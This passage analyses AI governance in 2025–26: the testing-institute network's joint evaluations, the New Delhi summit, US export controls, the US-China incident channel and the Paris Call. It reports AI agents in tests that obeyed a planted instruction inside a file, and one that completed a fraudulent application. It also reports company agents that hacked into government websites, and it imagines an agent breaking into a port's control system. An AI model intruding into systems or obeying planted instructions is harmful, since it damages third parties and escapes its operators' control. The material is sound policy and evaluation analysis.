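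The other reading is that the Trump administration could support work on measurement. American staff had helped analyse hacking tests for the Network in February 2025, but the United States took no part in the next joint exercise, which the members published in July, six weeks after Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI. By December the United States was hosting the Network's meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". NIST also said that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. It published this account in February 2026, the month the International AI Safety Report came out without American backing.

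Neither government said that the members had changed the name to keep the United States in the network, so this explanation is based on timing and on what NIST said about its motives. It is still plausible, and it doesn't rule out a retreat, since the members may have kept the American institute by giving up a word its government disliked. How much else they gave up depends on their joint work, which had been about measurement from the start.

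### What the joint tests compared

The Network published two joint exercises in 2025, after the small pilot of 2024.

| Exercise | What the members compared | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| February 2025 | Hacking ability in English and in translation | United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Agents faced with fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
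| July 2025 | Hacking by agents under different test settings | United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office |

For the language tests, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then judged the same answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, and the safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however,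 the models did worse in English than in other languages.

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often gave too much credit for a warning. In one test, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it helped the user invade the man's privacy.

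Some disagreements were unrelated to the model. Canadian reviewers checked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. They found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, even if translated accurately, no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The agent tests in July were harder to design. An agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, and decided which tools to use. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Other tasks called for some care, such as posting a list of tweets when one included a password.

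*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These are far below the scores in the February exercise, but not every failure was dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong at the execution stage. A more capable model could therefore score better without being more cautious. Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One went through with an application under a false identity while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly".

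The automated judges did worse with agents than with chat. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that it matters who controlled these tests. It examines each member's part in all three exercises and finds that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for scoring them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them. The published reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation, and either country may have chosen its role. But the speakers most likely to notice a faulty judge had little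 control over it. The members tested in two Indian languages, although no Indian institute belonged to the Network.

### How a setting changes a score

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes had scored the same model more than nine points apart on a reading test because they prompted it differently. For the hacking tests of July 2025, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office agreed on a common starting point and then changed one setting at a time. They used two sets of puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text: Intercode, with 79 tasks, and the much harder Cybench, with 40. (The software for running Cybench came from CAISI, even though the United States was not taking part.)

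Rewording the instructions or taking away one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on success overall. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) to 5 million, did not help much either. Only temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made much difference.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent chooses a sensible next command 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, so the odds are four to one. Changing the temperature to *T* raises those odds to the power 1/*T*. At a temperature of 0.55 they become about 12.4 to one, and the agent chooses badly about 7% of the time. At 1.15 they fall to about 3.3 to one, and it chooses badly 23% of the time. If a puzzle takes ten sensible commands in a row, the agent succeeds in 46% of attempts at the lower temperature and 7%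 at the higher one. Real agents can recover from a bad command, so the effect should be smaller for them.

It was still large for one of the two models, which the institutes called Model E. When they raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, its average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, so a score of 70% would drop to about 43%. The model tried more than twice as many different commands, but the extra variety did not improve its score. Two institutes that each tested Model E correctly, one at each temperature, would have reported very different abilities.

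Model F hardly reacted to the same change. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because the testers had also restricted it to the 64 most likely tokens at each step and cut off the least likely 5% of the probability. These limits remove most of the unlikely choices that a high temperature would otherwise allow. (The British institute's shorter summary swaps the two models.) In the fraud and privacy tests, South Korea varied the temperature of another model and found no significant effect. Using the same temperature for every test therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

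Other differences came from errors in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. The mistake lowered the model's score by 40 percentage points on that task, but by only about half a point across all 790 attempts. Faults in the virtual computers were more serious. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have caused part of the gap between the two models. Such faults are especially harmful when a government wants to know whether a model is dangerous, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

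### What the members agreed in Seoul, and what they left open

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they finished their first guidance document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside testers who use existing tests and score the results with software. Much of it builds on draft guidance from NIST, which fits the view that measurement gave the Americans a reason to stay in the network.

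The guidance settles the main disagreement from the pilot. Testers should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do. They should not refine their prompts on the questions they will use for the reported score, because that score would then partly measure how well the prompts fit those questions. The members call this mistake one of the most common and consequential in the field. With 100 questions, a tester might explore with a handful, refine the prompts on about 70 and keep the rest unseen until the end.

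They also advise testers to check automated judges against human ones, record settings such as temperature, and read the transcripts of failed attempts. Testers should look for cheating, such as finding the answers online, and report any sign that a model has recognised the test, since it may behave differently in real use. Open questions remain about how to detect that a model has recognised a test when its transcript doesn't mention it, what to test first when money is short, and whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough.

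UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how some members took up other open questions themselves. The Canadian institute argued that testers should publish their aims and methods but hold back details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The French institute recommended that testers first decide which results would change anyone's decision, then start with quick tests. Singapore's wrote about testing whole products as well as the models inside them.

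The guidance does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model makes novices more capable, or "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Anyone worried about biological weapons or loss of control would want those first. The members defend the omissions by saying that new testers will probably begin with automated tests and that later documents may cover the rest. They named agents as the next priority.

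In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no joint testing exercise published after July 2025. This is better evidence of a retreat than the network's new name. The published exercises had never included a test for loss of control, so the members did not abandon one when they removed "safety" from the name. But they do seem to have moved from testing models together to advising others on how to test them.

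### The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

The Network's members planned to meet next at the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The name had changed again, from "action" to "impact". India organised the declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras. The Week (2026) lists them:

- making AI resources available to more people
- growth that also benefits society
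- "secure and trusted AI"
- the use of AI in scientific research
- social empowerment through access to AI
- training and skills
- systems that are efficient, innovative and resilient.

Safety was the whole subject at Bletchley and part of one of the five themes in Paris. Of the seven themes in New Delhi, the closest to safety was "secure and trusted AI". Most of the others concerned who gets to use AI and how they benefit.

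The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many headlines gave the total as 88 countries, wrongly counting the organisations. More joined within days, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU.

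The Week, quoting the Indian government's release, listed the United States, China, Britain and Russia among the endorsers. The United States, China and Britain had not all endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley. China endorsed none of the government texts at Seoul, and the other two did not endorse the Paris text.

The declaration is not binding, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes its principles as voluntary. According to a summary by Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, the governments stressed international cooperation, respect for national sovereignty, and accessible, trustworthy AI. Because these are aims, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a government had violated them.

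The themes show what the hosts chose to emphasise, but they are a limited guide to what the text says about frontier risks and security. No theme is named after a frontier risk. "Secure" appears beside "trusted", much as it did in Seoul and Paris, where it described AI systems rather than the defence of the state. Respect for sovereignty concerns relations between states, but it suggests independence more than a race.

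That emphasis may help explain why the United States endorsed this text after refusing the one in Paris. It had reportedly objected there to multilateralism and to language on diversity and the environment, while Vance had asked for growth and innovation. Britain's decision is harder to explain, because it had complained in Paris that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, and neither subject appears among the New Delhi themes. Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two cases prove little, but they make Downing Street's denial that it was following Washington less convincing.

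### Trade fair or wider agenda

Vaishnaw said that India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment during the event, NewsX reported. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". It reported mixed feelings among people who had hoped that middle powers would gain a real say over a technology dominated by American and Chinese companies. A harsher criticism is that the summits had become trade fairs, where companies announce deals and governments add a declaration that commits them to nothing. The Paris summit had already given critics grounds for saying so, because talk of data centres crowded out frontier safety there.

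The reply is that a larger group of countries needs a broader agenda. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one. Most of them have no company building frontier models and no institute that could test one before release. Their ministers would have little to decide at a meeting about thresholds for severe risk, but they do have to decide how schools, hospitals and tax offices will use AI, and whether they can afford it.

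This argument has considerable merit, and wider access also raises safety questions. The Network's tests suggest that people who use a model in Kiswahili may get weaker protection than those who use it in English, and that the software meant to catch the problem is also less reliable in Kiswahili. A summit about adoption is a sensible place to discuss that.

But the reply only justifies adding subjects, not giving frontier risk less priority. The ministers at Seoul had already covered safety, innovation and inclusion in one statement, which 27 countries endorsed. Countries without frontier developers are also exposed to frontier risk, since a model that helps someone make a weapon or break into a power grid can do damage anywhere. They are less able than Britain or the United States to test these models themselves, so they have more reason to ask those who can for their findings.

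## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, as they had the Bletchley declaration in 2023. By the autumn they were also discussing AI directly, while the United States worked to keep China behind in the technology. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains that AI depends on, and the Commerce Department announced tighter limits on Chinese use of American chips. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi raised the dangers of AI.

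### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want a secure supply of what AI depends on, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Eight other countries attended its first meeting, in Washington in December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, six of them (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) signed the first declaration, and the White House aimed to counter China.

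China's strength in raw materials helps explain the focus on supply. *باكس سيليكا.. التحالف الذي يعيد رسم خريطة القوة* (2026), an opinion piece in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, cites International Energy Agency figures showing that in 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of sintered permanent magnets. A dispute over one mineral could therefore stop production lines for goods ranging from electric cars to weapons. The West has choke points too. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing and isn't among the November signatories either.

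Those signatories met at a retreat convened by Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints their San Francisco Declaration. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the seven earlier signatories, making ten. Six of the ten also belong to the international network of testing institutes. The network's other members (Canada, the EU, France and Kenya) did not sign.

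The signatories resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. They also affirmed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". They gave no dates or budget and used none of the words that American lawyers reserve for binding texts.

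The declaration does not name any frontier risks. The signatories define sensitive technologies partly by what a hostile actor could gain from stealing them, such as a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage". The definition includes software, so it probably covers the weights of a frontier model. A government could invoke the declaration if someone stole a model, but could hardly do so if the model deceived its operators. The word "misuse" appears once, and the text does not mention testing models or keeping control of them. The group on security and resilience could take up these subjects, though the text does not require it to.

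National security and competition, by contrast, appear throughout the text. The signatories affirmed that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and called leadership in strategic technologies critically important to national security. This joins the two framings, because if a country's lead is part of its security, anything that narrows the lead is a threat. This reasoning makes some sense where a rival supplies almost all the magnets used in weapons. But the signatories' definition of critical infrastructure also includes ports, logistics networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them, and a government could use it to describe much of ordinary trade policy as security.

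The signatories did not name China, but they wrote of "economic coercion" and "non-market policies", which are common American complaints about it. They explained in a footnote that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence, so not every partner had adopted Trump's term. Israel's government stressed the need to prevent leaks of sensitive know-how and reduce dependence on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

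### Closing the rental route to American chips

The United States already restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on the chips in third countries. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

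Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count together, so three linked sites that each rent 400 such chips to the same Chinese company would exceed the limit. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator later takes on such a customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

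The rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside export controls, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The law firm also reads the unusual credit to the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule.

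Some of the new limits affect America's partners. The United States now requires licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day BIS announced the rule. The rule is consistent with the declaration, whose signatories had stressed cooperation on enforcing their controls, but Singapore may wonder how much trust it has gained by signing if Washington treats it as a smuggling risk.

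Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November. China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States still licensed sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 to China, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said few orders had come in. Bessent, whose department had written the rule, was also the lead American official on relations with China and had negotiated the dialogue on AI.

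### The agent incidents and the talks that followed

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other people's systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, they had also entered American government pages, and reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed. These were safety failures, but a victim who sees only the intrusion may be unable to tell it from an attack by a foreign state.

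The two governments had begun to move towards talks before most of these disclosures. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University (2026) argued afterwards that the prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising" over the long term. In July, reports emerged of a planned official dialogue, the first under Trump. Asia Times (2026) summarises the doubts of Chinese state media and commentators, who thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead and would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Washington did tighten those controls in November.

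Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the White House's wording, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The fullest Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. On the American side, most of what is known about AI at that meeting comes from spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent.

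| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: a dialogue on risks and benefits | Established, with the next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed, with the next exchange "in November 2026" | Yes, on both sides |
| September: a channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, on both sides |
| September: the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned; the text uses "AI" | Only on the American side |
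| Shenzhen: safety risks and human control of AI | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" | Xi called for cooperation on both | Only on the Chinese side, as Xi's view |
| Shenzhen: human control of military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned in Xinhua's report | No |

The September accounts match closely on the dialogue and the channel, down to the phrase "risks and benefits", so officials had probably agreed on a common wording. The accounts differ slightly over terms. In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, Yang and Wang used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when they paraphrased Trump and the ordinary term for artificial intelligence when they paraphrased Xi. If Xi did agree to adopt Trump's word, Chinese state media had not yet done so.

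In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against safety or security risks from AI (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both) and to keep AI under human control at all times. Yang and Wang also report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Yang and Wang don't mention the incident channel or the dialogue, although the next exchange was due that month.

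### Bessent's account of the military understanding

Bessent described the understanding on military AI to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented it as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

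At the same gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint written declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). This restated an established position, which is easier than drafting a new one on AI. Even so, without a text on military AI, it is hard to know what Trump and Xi agreed.

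Bessent took part and has an interest in the trip looking successful, and Xinhua's report neither confirms nor contradicts his claim. The claim is plausible, since Xi had called for human control of AI in September and did so again in Shenzhen. Trump's remarks partly support it. He told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times report *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), but the White House did not answer the newspaper's request for more detail.

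Bessent also described the understanding in three ways in a single interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. If an unmanned patrol boat fired on a small vessel without human involvement, it would violate the first version but might be consistent with the other two if nobody considered the incident major. If software proposed a hundred targets and an officer approved each one after a few seconds, that would satisfy all three versions, even if the officer had no real chance to disagree.

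Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised this second problem with VOA. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He added that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The United States is also investing in autonomy. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones.

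### What an incident channel must define

The agreement on a channel is in writing, but neither government's account of September explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

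Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the control system of a Chinese port during a training run. Port staff notice strange commands and trace them to servers in the United States. Chinese officials need to know quickly whether this is an attack.

Someone must first decide whether the break-in counts as an incident. Before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This would exclude trivial faults, but Washington might see the break-in as a company's mistake while Beijing sees it as a threat to its security. In the first few hours, nobody may know that an AI agent was responsible. If the definition required proof, the channel would go unused when it was most needed, so it would be better to include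 any intrusion that could be mistaken for an attack and that either side suspects an AI system caused.

Wu's other two examples fit the channel less well. A company whose model has been stolen is unlikely to want its government to discuss the theft with the suspected thief. Finance officials would handle a market crash, and they would need different information than the people protecting a port would.

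Another problem is who would answer a call. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent developed the plan with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. They can set up a channel, but neither would know what an agent was doing during an incident. The company would have most of the facts, and the American official on duty would need to reach both the company and the testers at CAISSI. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. If the port also served the navy, officials would have to know beforehand which line to use.

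Berkowitz notes that some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The purpose is similar, but governments controlled the missiles during the Cold War. Here, Washington might first learn of the incident from the Chinese call.

The two sides must also decide what they may disclose. To reassure Beijing, an American official would want to name the company, say when the agent began operating and explain how to recognise its traffic. But explaining how the agent got in would reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere, and might show what an unreleased model can do. The Americans already classify such findings, and had asked companies to make even the British institute wait for access to new models. China would have secrets to protect too, such as how it detected the intrusion.

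The two governments could agree that a message should state at least when the intrusion began, which system it reached, that no government ordered it, and what the company has done to stop it. Such a message would reveal little, but a government could send one to disguise a real attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, said a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", but he saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that an attack was not deliberate.

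A channel can reduce that doubt but not remove it. If the intrusion stops soon after the call, that is some evidence of an accident, since an attacker would usually want to continue. Each government could also build credibility by reporting small incidents accurately before a serious one occurs.

### Can rivals cooperate on narrow risks?

The United States and China can both lose from the same accident. If Chinese officials mistook the port break-in for an attack and retaliated, the United States would suffer from a decision nobody in its government had made. The two countries can avoid that outcome without trusting each other or ending their competition. Bessent made a similar argument when CNBC asked how they could limit military AI while racing to develop it. He said the United States must stay ahead, but that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

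Talks may be easier for the side that believes it is winning the competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions. That confidence could fade, because recent Chinese open models were only months behind in the British and American institutes' tests. Chan also thought a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

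There are also good reasons to think rivalry will leave the talks without substance. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's own disclosures show that he is wrong about where attacks come from. His view is a poor starting point for an official whose job includes preparing for accidents caused by American AI agents.

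Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also called for care with its "bad elements". After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. These statements conflict unless Trump objects mainly to international bodies and would accept rules agreed between the two powers. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, seemed to make that distinction in September when he supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Trump may instead have been telling each audience what he thought it wanted to hear.

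Xi said that the two countries may compete over AI but "may cooperate even more", and that they should jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". Pax Silica and the chip rule are designed to guard against China, so Beijing could use this position to make cooperation on safety depend on better access to chips. The published accounts do not show that it has done so. But China trails in AI and has more to gain from sharing, so American officials have reason to ask how much of Xi's appeal concerns safety.

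The incident channel has the best chance of surviving these suspicions, because neither country would have to slow its development or hand over a model to answer a call. Earlier in November, Bessent suggested a more ambitious step when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would bring China into the kind of discussion it was left out of at Bletchley and Seoul, but each government would have to disclose something about how it looks for dangerous abilities. The understanding on military decisions would require the most restraint, because commanders would have to wait for a human decision when speed might win a battle.

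## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the preparations for Geneva

Ten days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent took part in a meeting on AI risks that President Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people attended, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

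The meeting continued talks that leaders and AI executives had begun at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It was not part of the summit series, but the Paris Call addresses frontier risk far more fully than the statement that 58 countries had endorsed in Paris 21 months earlier, which named no such risk.

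### Two lists of signatories

It is hard to establish which states signed because the published lists differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list from the Canadian prime minister's office. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the whole text, gives a longer list of states.

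| | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

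The Canadian list of states is probably right, since ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* give the same six. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders joined the meeting, so someone may have copied an attendance list.

The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham took part but does not mention a signature, which would be an odd omission if he had signed. The evidence on Japan is less clear. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first governments to endorse the Call. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed after the meeting that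 states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which she could have said whether or not she had signed.

Ten companies signed the Call, none of them Chinese. Some reports mention seven, which is the number whose executives attended. Four of the best-known signatories (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI) are American companies whose own government did not accept the text. Al Bayan reported that the EU, which has some of the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, had no official representative at the meeting. The Call remains open to new signatories.

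### "Safety" and "security" in the title

The pairing of "safety" and "security" in the English title of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is thin evidence of a deliberate compromise between the two vocabularies. The Élysée's French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has only *sécurité*. French can mark the difference, and the first sentence of the French text does so with the adjectives *sûre* and *sécurisée*, where the English has "safe" and "secure", but the hosts did not carry the distinction into their own title. The ministers at Seoul had also already used the same English phrase four times.

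In the body of the Call, "security" mostly refers to cybersecurity and the design of AI systems. The phrase "national security" does not appear, and the text does not present AI as a contest between states.

French officials used a national security framing elsewhere. In October Macron devoted a defence council, the meeting where French leaders settle matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence, entirely to AI. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* quotes the Élysée describing AI as a strategic field that raises major issues of national security and sovereignty. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that, in an interview on the day of the Call, Macron named children, "democratic security" and national security as three areas of danger. The Call therefore shows what France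 could agree on with its partners and the companies, but it is a poor guide to how the French state thinks about AI.

### Loss of control, compared with Bletchley

At Bletchley, governments had written of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Paris signatories wrote more plainly of "loss of control", which they attributed to the growing autonomy of models and to misalignment. They listed misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same sentence, and wanted evaluations to focus on all of these dangers.

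The term appears again in the passage on reporting, which covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents". In 2023 loss of control was a possibility that governments wanted to understand. By November 2026 several companies had disclosed that their agents had entered other people's systems, and officials needed a category for such events. A government that signed the Call could not easily argue that AI security is only about criminals and hostile states.

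The governments at Bletchley had used stronger language about the scale of harm, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris text contains "serious harm", "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks", but not "catastrophic".

### Independent evaluation, and what stays secret

Macron summed up the commitments under three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

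The Call uses firmer verbs than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories repeatedly "commit" and in one place "agree", a word that American lawyers reserve for binding texts. This wording does not make the Call binding, because companies, which cannot be parties to a treaty, signed the same promises as governments.

Governments, researchers and developers committed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Today, anyone comparing two models has to work through documents in which each company chooses its own tests. A repository would make comparison much easier, and might also show which models have had no outside testing.

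What goes into the repository depends on what counts as sensitive. Suppose a government institute finds that a new model can take over a company's network without human help. It could publish the score and keep the method of attack secret, or it could publish nothing, on the grounds that criminals could use the score itself to choose a model. The Call has no rule for choosing between these options, and the most important results, on hacking and weapons, are the most likely to be left out. American officials had already told their testing centre to stop publishing its assessments for much the same reason.

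A standard format is also of little use without standard methods, as the testing institutes learned from their 2024 pilot. The signatories looked to the institutes' international network for these methods, but its first guidance leaves out those that a framework focused on misuse and loss of control would need most, such as tests of agents. The network's ten members, listed in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also include the United States, so American testers may help write methods for a framework that their government has not joined.

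Developers hedged their own commitment heavily. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets in a few testers on its own terms could reasonably say it has complied. The wording may also protect OpenAI and Anthropic from being caught between Washington and Britain's institute, as they were in September.

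### Alerts after an incident

An agent that a company is training in one country might break into a hospital's computers in another, and either the developer or the hospital might find out first. Under the arrangements the signatories have in mind, the developer would tell its government, that government would warn others, and rival companies would hear in time to check their own agents for the same behaviour. Everyone would need to classify incidents the same way, or one government would raise an alarm over something another had filed as a software fault.

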